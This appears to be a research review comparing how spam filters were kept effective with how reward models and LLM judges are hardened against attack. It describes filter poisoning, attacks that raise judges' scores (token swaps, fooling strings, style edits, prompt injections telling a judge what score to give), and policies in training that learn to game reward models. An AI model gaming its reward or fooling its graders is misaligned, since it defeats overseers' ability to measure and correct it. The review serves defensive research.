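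It is also unclear what ended image spam. Better filters are an obvious candidate, but image spam also cost more to send because it used more bandwidth. In a later version of their study, *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) suggest that spammers used few images because mail systems such as Gmail hid them until the reader chose to display them. That would have made an image less useful even if the message reached the inbox.

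Image spam came back after a decline. In the Spam Archive, the share of messages with an attached image fell to 0.06% in 2017, then rose to almost 4% in 2018. Spam images also changed over time. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which classifiers did much better on an image collection from 2008 than on newer spam images. A filter that no longer catches an old trick may therefore need new examples when the trick returns.

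### Malware classifiers also age

In Košťál and Jureček's tests, the 2018 EMBER model missed most of one collection of unaltered malware, while EMBER2024 caught nearly all of it. This suggests that malware classifiers become less effective over time, but it doesn't show how quickly, because the two classifiers differ in more than the age of their training data. A cleaner test would be to freeze one classifier and run it on new files month after month, as Lynam did with spam.

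The malware evasion contests don't show a trend either. Attackers did worse in 2021 than in the two previous years, but they faced different classifiers each time, so the results can't establish whether real antivirus products became harder to evade.

### What retraining achieved, and how attackers could exploit it

Retraining worked well when the labels were good. The best learning version of SpamAssassin in Lynam's eight-month test missed 1.51% of spam and wrongly blocked 6 of 9,038 legitimate messages. Filters also improved in the following years. On one public collection from 2005, Bogofilter gave a random spam message a lower spam score than a random legitimate one about once in 2,100 pairs. A later method that combined many filters did so about once in 14,000 pairs. Both were tested on the same mail, so the improvement came from better filtering, but it doesn't show how spammers would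 have responded.

Labels from real users are much worse. In a 2008 competition that Lynam describes, one filter had an error of 0.038% on a live stream of mail collected for the contest. On a provider's private mail, with feedback from real users, its error was 5.67%, about 150 times higher. The users' labels were often late or missing, and some were wrong. The organizers graded the filters with the same labels, so the filter may have been right in some cases counted as errors.

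Retraining a filter with new examples of only one kind of mail can also go wrong. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack combined new spam with older legitimate mail, the filter caught almost all spam but blocked a large share of new legitimate messages. It had learned to tell new mail from old, using clues such as dates and the version numbers of mail servers. They found these clues by training the filter to separate old messages from new ones and checking which features it used. After they removed the clues, mixing old and new mail no longer caused the problem.

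Attackers can also use incoming mail to change a filter that learns from it, which is called poisoning. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which Jáñez-Martino and colleagues summarize. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. When the recipient correctly marks them as spam, the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

The word weights of a naive Bayes filter show why a few messages can be enough. Suppose the training mail includes 1,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 10 of them (1%) and in 2.2% of legitimate mail. Its weight is

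$$\log\frac{0.010}{0.022} \approx -0.79$$

The attacker now gets 20 messages that contain the word into the spam. It appears in 30 of 1,020 spam messages, or 2.9%, and its weight becomes

$$\log\frac{0.0294}{0.022} \approx +0.29$$

The word used to indicate legitimate mail and now indicates spam. Five such words raise a legitimate message's score by about 5.4. A message that used to score −2 would then score 3.4, and a filter with a cut-off of 2.2 would block it. The 20 messages can have this effect on every word in a dictionary at once.

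The attack makes the filter block good mail, which could lead its owner to switch it off. A spammer who wants to get spam through instead needs bad examples labelled "good", as in Košťál and Jureček's experiment with mislabelled malware.

Nelson and colleagues found two defences that worked against the dictionary attack, but expected an attacker who knew more about the victim's mail to be harder to stop. Their experiments showed that poisoning is possible, but did not measure how often spammers tried it or how much mail it affected.

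### Did signals outside the text matter more?

Many people think spam became bearable because filters stopped relying on the text. A spammer can rewrite a message for free, but needs new computers or network addresses to change where it comes from. Filters can therefore use the sender's reputation, the record of what an address or domain has sent before.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained spam filters on whole messages, on bodies alone and on headers alone (headers include information about a message's route). The filter trained on whole messages worked best, the header-only filter was nearly as good, and the body-only filter was much worse. The body-only filter also got worse the most as its training mail aged. For one recipient, its error rose from about 0.02% when it was trained on recent mail to 0.1% when the mail was ten months older. The researchers suggest that spammers kept changing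 the content of their messages, while the botnets that sent them changed much less.

However, this filter still learned from text, and some header clues are easy to forge. It didn't look up the sender's reputation. The toolkit that Lynam helped develop couldn't test such lookups either, because blacklists change constantly, partly in response to the filters that use them. Researchers could replay old mail, but they couldn't recreate the blacklist as it was when the mail arrived, so the long-run studies left out the signals that may have mattered most.

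A magazine test of 41 commercial filters, which Lynam summarizes, allowed live lookups of sender reputation. Over two weeks, nine of the ten filters with published results missed between 1% and 5% of spam, and the tenth missed 14%. The best did about as well as the best learning filters in the laboratory. But the tests used different mail, and the magazine didn't rerun the commercial filters without the lookups, so it's unknown how much sender reputation helped.

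Most blacklists updated hourly, so a spammer with enough bandwidth could send tens of millions of messages from an address before the block took effect. But blacklists forced spammers to keep finding new computers to send from, which was harder than rewording their messages.

Two authentication systems from the mid-2000s, Sender ID and DomainKeys Identified Mail, let a receiving server check whether a message really came from the domain it named. Spammers could still pass the check by registering their own domains, but they could no longer use the reputation of a domain that had adopted the system. In 2003, a forged header had been enough to earn credit from SpamAssassin. Authentication let filters give credit for something that spammers couldn't simply copy. At first, more spammers than legitimate senders used Sender ID, but by early 2007 almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with it.

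Action against botnets had the most visible effect. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company that served several large botnets. Daily spam fell abruptly for one of the two recipients Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied. A better filter could not have caused this drop, because filters don't reduce the amount of spam that arrives. The gain may not have lasted, because the Cutwail botnet reached its peak six months later.

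Fast central updates are the other part of the explanation. SpamAssassin's main releases between 2002 and 2009 came 9 to 29 months apart, and the smaller ones in between changed few rules. Hotmail had more than 100,000 volunteers labelling messages every day by 2007, and Microsoft could train a new filter on a million messages in about an hour. Cylance's antivirus patch took three days. A quick update gives attackers less time to reuse a successful message or file, even if they soon find another. This is a good argument for central updates, but none of these studies measured how much less spam got through when the same filter was updated faster.

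## Does retraining make reward models safe to optimize against?

Retraining on fresh examples kept spam filters useful for years, and developers can do something similar with a reward model, called adversarial training. They attack the model to find bad answers that it scores highly, retrain it with those answers labeled as bad, and attack it again. This usually works against the attack that produced the examples. It is much less clear how well it works against other attacks, because few studies have tried them on the retrained model.

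### Two rounds of Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues developed their attack, Adv-RM, partly to produce training data. They label each successful attack as the rejected answer and pair it with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target scores above average. They rely on a filter rather than human review of these labels. The filter keeps an attack only if the two reward models disagree about it far more than they do about ordinary answers (at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average).

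Disagreement between reward models makes sense as a label only for strange text. In the team's artificial setting, where one reward model's scores served as the truth, disagreement between two others had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05). For the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70, so those that caused the most disagreement tended to be the worst.

In each round, the team added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

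In RLHF, policies also kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the retrained models as with an ordinary reward model. In the artificial setting, though, the best policy from any point in training was only slightly better than the best one without adversarial training. The main benefit was that quality didn't fall after its peak. A developer who knows exactly when to stop training would gain less, but few developers can measure quality well enough to know. Scores on the first RewardBench barely reflected the change, rising only from 83.3 to 84.0.

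Two rounds of Adv-RM, an adversarial training method, tripled the compute needed for RLHF. Ordinary RLHF took 224 hours on A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy, while the total with Adv-RM was 672. Each round takes about as much compute as another complete RLHF run because training an attacker takes as much as training a policy. Including about 1,000 attacks in the training data produced the best policies. Adding more made the policies worse, which the researchers attribute to the attacks being too similar.

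The team didn't report trying any other attack on the retrained models. They ran TextFooler's synonym swaps, and a method that rewrites answers in styles such as biblical prose, only on models without adversarial training. They also retrained only their own 8-billion-parameter models, not the large published models they had attacked. The result therefore shows that one attacker could no longer find successful attacks on one kind of model.

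### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

Tamber and colleagues trained reward models against several attacks and then tested each one against all of them. During training, they made an altered copy $\tilde{y}$ of each answer $y$ with a single edit, and penalized the model if the copy scored higher:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + w\,\max\{0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\}^2$$

If an edit raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is $0.25w$, but there is no penalty if it lowers the score. The constant $w$ controls how much robustness matters relative to fitting the annotators' choices.

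The edits came from the attacks described earlier, including crude character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes no words but shifts the answer's embeddings slightly in the direction that most worsens the model's performance. The combined version used all four. The table shows attack success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with the average number of edits in brackets.

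| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.3% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.0% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
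| All four | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training made crude edits and gradient-guided swaps considerably harder, but the masked-model search, which none of the training methods used, still succeeded 97% of the time. That search needs no gradients and leaves the most readable text, so an outsider would probably choose it.

The combined training slowed the masked-model search. Excluding failures, which count as 512 edits each, an attack took about 70 edits instead of 45. The success rate barely changed, perhaps partly because some of these edits also improved the answer.

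Training a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. In rerankers, search models that sort retrieved passages, training against inserted text raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%. Tamber and colleagues also found with a search model that testing with a small attack budget can exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training.

Hardening reduced accuracy only slightly. The combined model averaged 62.9 on two preference benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for the ordinary one. It also improved RLHF modestly. Gemini 3 Flash compared policies on 1,774 prompts and preferred the one trained with the hardened reward model 46.3% of the time, and the one trained with the ordinary model 42.6% of the time. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The policies trained with hardened models also drifted less from their starting point. However,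 the judge also preferred the policy trained with the ordinary reward model to the starting model, so this experiment doesn't show whether hardening would have prevented a collapse.

There is some evidence that a different kind of defence carries over better. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another, the auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Exploitation also spread across domains, as a model trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic although it had not been rewarded for sycophancy.

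### Master-RM and the strings that came later

After finding ten strings that fooled judges, Zhao and colleagues built a judge to resist them. They started with the 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it NO. A typical example is a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples and called the results Master-RMs.

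The new examples included none of the ten strings, yet the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted them only 0.1% of the time on average. Its Cohen's kappa with human graders was 0.90, about the same as Multi-sub RM's 0.91, so it hadn't simply learned to answer NO.

Li and colleagues later tested Master-RM with their own strings. The table compares it with two judges built on the same base model. In the last two columns, a judge counts as fooled on a question if any string in a large pool works.

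| Judge | Extra training | Ten known strings (average) | New strings, MATH | New strings, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 12.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Master-RM | The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 9.6% | 8.9% |

Across four benchmarks, the new strings fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions. Master-RM did far better than the untrained judge, Qwen2.5-7B, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the search used Qwen2.5-7B's own predictions to find strings for it, while Master-RM and Multi-sub RM faced strings from other models.

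The comparison with Multi-sub RM shows that practice at grading ordinary answers provided most of the protection. The 20,000 first sentences removed nearly all of the remaining weakness to the known strings but made almost no difference to the new ones. A developer who had tested Master-RM only on the ten strings would have greatly overestimated the patch's effect.

### Hardening a judge before training

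Li and colleagues also used their strings to retrain judges as a defence. Half of the 10,000 training examples were correct answers. The other half included bare strings, ordinary wrong answers, and strings embedded in plausible solutions. To test whether the protection generalized, they trained each judge on strings from its own model family and tested it on strings from other families.

This worked very well for Qwen3-30B. The share of questions on which at least one unfamiliar string succeeded fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. The same recipe didn't help Omni-Judge, whose rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%. Many of Omni-Judge's training strings imitated the markers that separate turns in a conversation, while most of the strings that still fooled it imitated the heading above the reference answer. Li and colleagues then sorted the training strings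 into nine kinds and weighted each kind equally, which lowered the rate to 10.0%.

The choice of strings mattered far more than the number. Retraining on ten strings spread across the kinds lowered Omni-Judge's rate to 4.0%, but with 50 strings, mostly of two kinds, the rate rose to 99.9%, much worse than with no retraining. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the numbers may be unstable, but the pattern fits Bukharin and colleagues' finding that too many similar attacks do harm.

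Li and colleagues then repeated their search on the hardened judges' own predictions and found nothing that worked. They also repeated it on two other models with a different random seed, which produced 3,954 new strings. On 10.3% of questions, at least one of these strings fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B. The larger pool may explain part of the rise from 0.4%, since a question counts if any string succeeds. Even so, strings found on other models could still fool a judge on which the search had found nothing.

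Training runs gave a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter policy in 20 runs of 500 steps each, ten with the original Qwen3-30B judge and ten with the hardened one. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the policy's 8,000 answers.

| | MATH: original | MATH: hardened | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
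| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average wrongly accepted answers per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Policy's accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Most of the original judge's errors came from empty answers, which the policies had learned to give on their own. Across the 20 runs with each judge, hardening cut these errors from 11,594 to 74, so training on strings also protected the judge against empty answers. But training still went wrong in two of the ten hardened runs on MATH, where the average answer shrank to under 30 words by the end, even though this earned the policy little reward.

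Reward hacking also persisted in two other setups. A 7-billion-parameter policy produced 96 to 191 wrongly accepted answers in each of three runs, and all five runs with General-Verifier collapsed. Li and colleagues had not hardened the judges in either setup, so these results show that the problem extends beyond the main experiment but don't show that hardening failed. Nobody has reported a run with the hardened judge and a larger policy, or a second round of hardening on the strings that still worked.

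### Retraining on what the policy found

The clearest test of retraining comes from the health company Sword Health. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write replies in counselling conversations, using a scalar reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but the Qwen model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

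The team collected the habits the policy had exploited and built about 15,000 new pairs from them. In each pair, the chosen reply had none of these habits and the rejected reply had at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. When they trained a new policy against it, the MindEval score rose and then fell again while the reward kept climbing. The new policy exploited mostly different habits.

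The retrained model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before. Neither number gave any warning of what would happen in training.

This result is consistent with Adv-RM's, because Bukharin and colleagues showed only that training could continue for longer. It also resembles the runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern a policy had exploited and the policy switched to another pattern.

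Baldo and colleagues had more success correcting the reward while training was under way. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 of the policy's answers and could describe one new habit to penalize. A smaller judge then checked every answer for the habits on the list, and each one cost the answer 0.5 points:

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed habits in } y)$$

With this method, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. A similar experiment on creative writing also ended with better results, while the policy trained without penalties put the word "galactic" in almost all its stories. The method works more like a frequently updated spam filter than a single retraining. But it can penalize a habit only after the habit appears, and it relies on a second judge that a policy might also learn to fool.

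### What do ensembles miss?

A developer can also train against several reward models at once, called an ensemble. For a given answer, suppose model $k$ makes an error $b + \varepsilon_k$, where $b$ is an error that all the models share and $\varepsilon_k$ is its own. The error of the average of $K$ models is

$$b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_k$$

If four reward models have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.5. But if all four overrate an answer by 2 points, the average does too.

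Averaging the models' scores may not be enough even when only one model is wrong. Suppose three models score a piece of gibberish at −1 and the fourth scores it at 5. The average is 0.5, higher than an ordinary answer that all four score at 0. A stricter rule penalizes disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the gibberish scores about −0.8, below the ordinary answer. Bukharin and colleagues tested both rules, and Adv-RM gave more stable training than either. They suggest that penalizing disagreement adds noise because disagreement is a poor indicator of the quality of ordinary answers.

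*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, which shared more errors. Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed on some exploits because all their members made similar mistakes.

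Adding more models to the ensemble wouldn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training with a growing ensemble converges on the policy that best fits the models' average reward, including any bias they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that some shared errors are harmless. If every model overrates all the answers to one prompt equally, the ranking of those answers stays the same, so the dangerous errors are those that favour some answers over others.

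Ensembles should therefore help more against flaws specific to one model, such as Skywork's high scores for repeating the prompt, than against the preferences for length, flattery and confidence that Fein and colleagues found in several reward models. Combining a few public reward models doesn't guarantee much variety, because many of them start from the same Llama or Qwen models.

### When is a higher cost enough?

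When retraining makes a reward model harder to attack, an outsider with a copy of the model mostly has to search longer. The masked-model search scores 256 texts at each step, so the combined training of Tamber and colleagues raised the average search from about 12,000 scorings to 21,000. The extra scoring is a small obstacle for an attacker with a rented chip, who needs only one success.

A policy in training is easier to stop than an outside attacker because it can't extend its search. It has to produce a pattern by chance, and the pattern has to earn enough reward to spread. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, no pattern that began with fewer than 1.92 rewarded answers per step was the first to take hold. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them stays below that level if the judge accepts it less than about 19% of the time. Cutting the judge's false-positive rate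 from 61% to 10% could therefore prevent an exploit during training, even though an outsider could still succeed with the same pattern one time in ten.

The judge has to be that strict about every pattern the policy writes often, including those that become common only later in training. At least one judge was strict enough about the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues tried. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to check answers against a reference, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy trained against it learned to exploit it. But xVerify's job is unusually narrow, and Sword Health's reward model couldn't use the same check because a counselling reply has no reference answer.

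## How much protection does secrecy give?

A developer who can't train the flaws out of a reward model could keep its weights private instead. Secrecy doesn't stop a policy in training from exploiting the flaws, because the policy receives the scores either way. Outsiders lose access to gradients and unlimited private queries, but they can still use any scores the developer returns to find an attack, or build one on a public model and hope it transfers.

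### Attacking through the scores

Zhang and colleagues trained their gibberish attacker on scores alone, and GPT-4o accepted short strings as complete answers, so hiding a model's weights doesn't stop every attack. But training an attacker takes many scores, and the owner of a closed model could notice the requests for them.

Attacks that change only an answer's style take far fewer attempts. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) allowed 25 per question against OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open judges. Its method, BITE, starts from a good answer. In each round it picks a version from a small pool, chooses one of eight style edits (such as changing the length or the tone), has a helper model make the edit, and sends the result to the judge. The best versions stay in the pool.

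BITE chooses the edit $b$ with the highest value of

$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_b + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_b^{-1} x}$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the question and the current answer. The first term estimates how much the edit will raise the score, based on earlier rounds. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by $\alpha$, which shrinks as BITE tries the edit more often. Suppose lengthening the answer has an estimated gain of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Changing the tone, which BITE has tried only once, has an estimated gain of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.5, for a total of 0.7. BITE tries the change of tone because its total is higher.

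On a 9-point scale, BITE raised scores by an average of 1.4 points on o3-mini and 1.7 on Gemini. These gains are somewhat inflated because BITE keeps the best of its attempts, and a judge whose scores vary between readings will sometimes give a high one by luck. The learning also added little on research papers, where BITE raised Gemini's average score from 5.28 to 7.44 and randomly chosen edits raised it to 7.18. BITE raised o3-mini's average on the papers only from 7.43 to 7.67.

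The experiment shows that outsiders can make good answers look better to a closed judge, but it didn't test whether they could make a bad answer beat a good one. This kind of attack would be hard to prevent by limiting queries, since an ordinary customer might easily send 25 queries.

### Building the attack on another model

An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on attacks developed on another model also working on the target. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, showed early on that this could work. They searched for words that, when added to the end of any text, raised the score it got from FlanT5, a small open model. They tried every word in an English word list, kept the best one, and then looked for the next. Four words raised FlanT5's average rating of chatbot replies from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5.

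They then tried the phrases on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Phrases built to raise chatbot replies' ratings for continuity worked on all three. Phrases for overall quality worked less well on the stronger models, and results on summaries were mixed. Shorter phrases worked better on GPT-3.5, possibly because the later words in the longer ones were fitted to quirks of FlanT5. These models are now very old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

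In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) measured how often prompt injections, text that tells the judge what score to give, work on one judge after being developed on another. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. Attacks developed on one open judge worked on other open judges 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, but they worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 22.4% to 35.2% of the time.

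The lower rates look like evidence that secrecy helps. However, the closed models also resisted direct attacks better, as the table shows.

| Attack | Open judges, direct | Open to open | Closed judges, direct | Open to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 61.4% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| Rare words, then an instruction | 50.6% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Instruction inside relevant text | 61.0% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 32.5% |
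| Search guided by the judge's scores | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.3% | 35.2% |

Attackers who had to practise on an open model lost at most about a fifth of their success rate. Most of the closed models' advantage came from being harder to fool rather than from secrecy. The comparison is rough because the transfer tests used only attacks that had already worked on the first model. A plain instruction should also lose little in transfer because it isn't fitted to a particular judge. The search-based attack was fitted to one, and it lost the most.

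Attacks can also transfer between different kinds of scorer. Li and colleagues took strings that had changed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's yes-or-no verdict and tried them on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores from 1 to 5. Without the strings, LMUnit gave at least 4 points to 37.7% of the rejected answers from the first RewardBench. With them, that share averaged 80.9%. The effect is large, but it was measured on a single target, which also belongs to the Llama family and made many mistakes even without the strings.

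In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), natural-sounding text tuned on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model pushed an item up a ranking. On three other open models, the item's average position stayed within about half a place of its position on Llama. The attack was weaker on GPT-5.1, a closed model, where the average position was 5.76, compared with 3.37 on Llama.

### Why do some attacks transfer?

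Bukharin and colleagues' attacks transferred weakly from Skywork's reward model and not at all between NVIDIA's two. Much of this follows from their method, which rewards text that the target model scores high and a second reward model scores low. Training therefore steers the attacker away from flaws that both models share, which are the ones that would transfer. For example, suppose both models overrate long answers, but only the target overrates answers without punctuation. If the second model's score has a weight of 10, a longer answer that raises both scores by 1 changes the attacker's reward by $1 - 10 = -9$. Removing the punctuation raises only the target's score, so an increase of 1 there adds 1 to the reward.

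The attack on NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model used NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model as the second model, so an attack practically had to fail to transfer between the two to count as a success. The result is therefore little evidence of whether an attacker who wanted transfer could get it.

The protection secrecy gives also depends on the kind of flaw. *JevAdvBench* (2026) covers models that return a decision and a confidence level instead of grading answers. Attacks developed on one of them, Jev, were reused unchanged on eight open models and reversed 34.0% to 51.7% of their correct decisions. Misleading context, such as a flawed argument, transferred best. It succeeded 73.4% to 90.9% of the time on five of the models, compared with 67.5% on Jev. Changes to wording or layout succeeded less than 13% of the time on all eight. Any model that reads an argument can be misled by it, but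 a preference for a certain layout depends more on how the model was trained.

Style attacks on judges fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues found that answers tuned to one judge rarely worked on another. When they related each judge's scores to 18 style features, nearly all the judges rewarded length and italics but differed on many other features. For example, Gemini and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave them lower scores.

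Attacks tuned on Qwen3-235B transferred comparatively well to other judges, but Qwen resisted attacks tuned on those judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that other developers trained their models on Qwen's outputs, so the models picked up its preferences. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Related models sometimes share flaws. On Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama 3, Li and colleagues' strings from other Llama models succeeded on 99.1% of questions, while a larger set from unrelated families succeeded on 30.4%. This is probably because Omni-Judge's main flaw involved the Llama family's conversation markers. For Qwen3-30B, the origin of the strings made almost no difference (99.4% against 98.3%).

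Finally, an attack can fail on new material, even against the same model, if it fits its practice material too closely. Tiwari and colleagues found tokens for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that still scored highly after small changes to the tokens, but these tokens failed on new mathematics problems.

A low transfer rate also gives less protection if the attacker can try more than once, as spammers and benchmark cheats usually can. If each transferred attack works 22% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

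### The copied spam filter

Proofpoint, an email security company, kept its spam model private but wrote a score from it into the headers of the messages it checked. Customers used these headers to see how the filter had rated their mail. Outsiders could sometimes see them too, because if they wrote to an address that didn't exist, a mail server behind the filter could return the message with the score still attached.

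*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) published code that used collections of scored emails to train a copy of the model. Scores gave them much more information than verdicts would have. Lowd and Meek's attackers needed thousands of test messages because each one revealed only whether the filter had blocked it. With scores, an attacker can send the same message with and without a word and see roughly how much the word changes the score. A model trained on many scored messages estimates these effects together, and the attacker can then use it to test new wording in private.

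The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an official US record of the flaw, warns that the copy could help attackers write malicious emails that score well. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers got such emails past the live system. Neither entry gives a success rate, so it is hard to know how useful the copy was.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied engine was one of several, and its score was an intermediate result that didn't directly determine whether a message was blocked. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its model separately for each recipient, so a single copy could not have matched it.

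Proofpoint's reply is fairly convincing about the damage, although the company concedes that all versions of the email product were affected and that some customers lacked the newer engine. The reply also gives little support for secrecy, since the protections it describes are frequent updates, variation between recipients and several independent checks. Proofpoint also told customers how to stop returned messages from carrying scores, and said they could remove the headers without making the filter less effective.

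An attacker can learn still more by reverse engineering closed software that runs on a customer's own computer, as happened with Cylance. Elze (2026) reported in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* that language models had cut such work on five commercial security products from weeks to days. A reward model that stays on its developer's servers doesn't have this particular weakness.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

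Secrecy also keeps out people who would report a flaw or help fix it. Christian and colleagues could score every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models because anyone could download the models. Fein and colleagues likewise compared biases across available models.

Biases that came to light *only* because the weights were public are harder to find. The closest case is Skywork's high scores for answers that repeat the prompt, which Bukharin and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, found in another company's model. But their attack needed only scores, so they could have made the same discovery if Skywork had offered just a scoring service. NVIDIA could have found the flaws in its own two models without releasing them. Yang and colleagues measured the style biases of o3-mini and Gemini through ordinary paid access.

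Still, outsiders can audit a closed model this way only if its owner lets them query it. OpenAI and Google sell access to general models that can act as judges, but they aren't known to offer access to the reward models they use in training, so outsiders can't check those for even the simplest biases.

Some work does require the weights. Li and colleagues needed them to examine the numbers inside the judges and to retrain the judges on attacks. Their attack strings came from six general-purpose models, but retraining on them also hardened two specialized judges that were not used in the search. On one of them, Multi-sub RM, retraining cut the success rate of strings from unrelated families from 1.5% to 0.5%. The developer of a small judge could therefore use a shared collection of attack strings instead of paying for a search.

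If attacks transfer from one judge to another, defenders benefit too, because the examples used to harden one judge can help harden others. If every judge had its own flaws, each developer would have to find them separately. Tamber and colleagues found similar weaknesses in search models, reward models and language models that write text, and argue more broadly that researchers should stop studying defences for each application in isolation.

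Public weights also let researchers repeat each other's experiments. Two teams got very different results for General-Verifier, and anyone can still download it and find out why. That would be impossible with a closed judge that its owner had retired.

### Between full release and secrecy

One compromise is gated access, where people must register before downloading a model. Li and colleagues plan to release their strings this way, along with records of which verdicts the strings changed. Registration discourages casual misuse and lets the publisher know whom to warn about a problem, but a registered user can pass the files on. Elze, who works for a security consultancy, argues that sales restrictions on security products slow down independent researchers and do little to stop attackers. That is a practitioner's judgment, and no one seems to have measured how well gating works for reward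 models.

A developer could instead keep the weights private and offer a scoring service. A limit of a few hundred queries would prevent the longest word-swapping searches but would still allow BITE. Returning a rounded score or only a ranking would reveal less per query but would also make the service less useful for audits.

A developer could instead release a sibling of the reward model it uses, meaning one trained in much the same way. No one seems to have tested this with a real release, but there is some indirect evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in the random order of their training data. Their attack still succeeded with one as the target and the other as the second model, so even close siblings can have different flaws.

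But that attacker was looking for differences. One looking for shared flaws would probably find many, given how well the Llama strings worked on Omni-Judge. Making a sibling less useful for attacking the private model also makes an outside audit of the sibling less informative about the private model.

There is better evidence for a private second judge, where the developer publishes the main reward model and keeps another one secret to check its results. Maloyan and Namiot tested committees of judges with different architectures. Their four attacks succeeded 15.3% to 26.8% of the time against five judges and 10.2% to 19.3% against seven. A decision needed at least 60% of the judges to agree, so an attack on seven judges had to succeed against at least five of them.

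Voting explains much of this improvement. The plain instruction succeeded 46% of the time on average. If each of seven judges independently obeyed it at that rate, five or more would obey it in about 17% of attempts. The measured rate was 12.4%. It is a little surprising that the committee did better than it would if the judges' errors were independent, because the same study found that attacks transfer. The study also names only five judges, so the make-up of the larger committee is unclear. The general result is believable, but the exact figures need to be replicated.

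The second judge is safer as a monitor outside the reward. If its score becomes part of the reward, the policy trains against it and may learn to fool both judges. Sword Health's separate benchmark, for example, revealed falling quality while the reward climbed. The developer should probably ignore small disagreements between the judges, which indicate little about the quality of ordinary answers.

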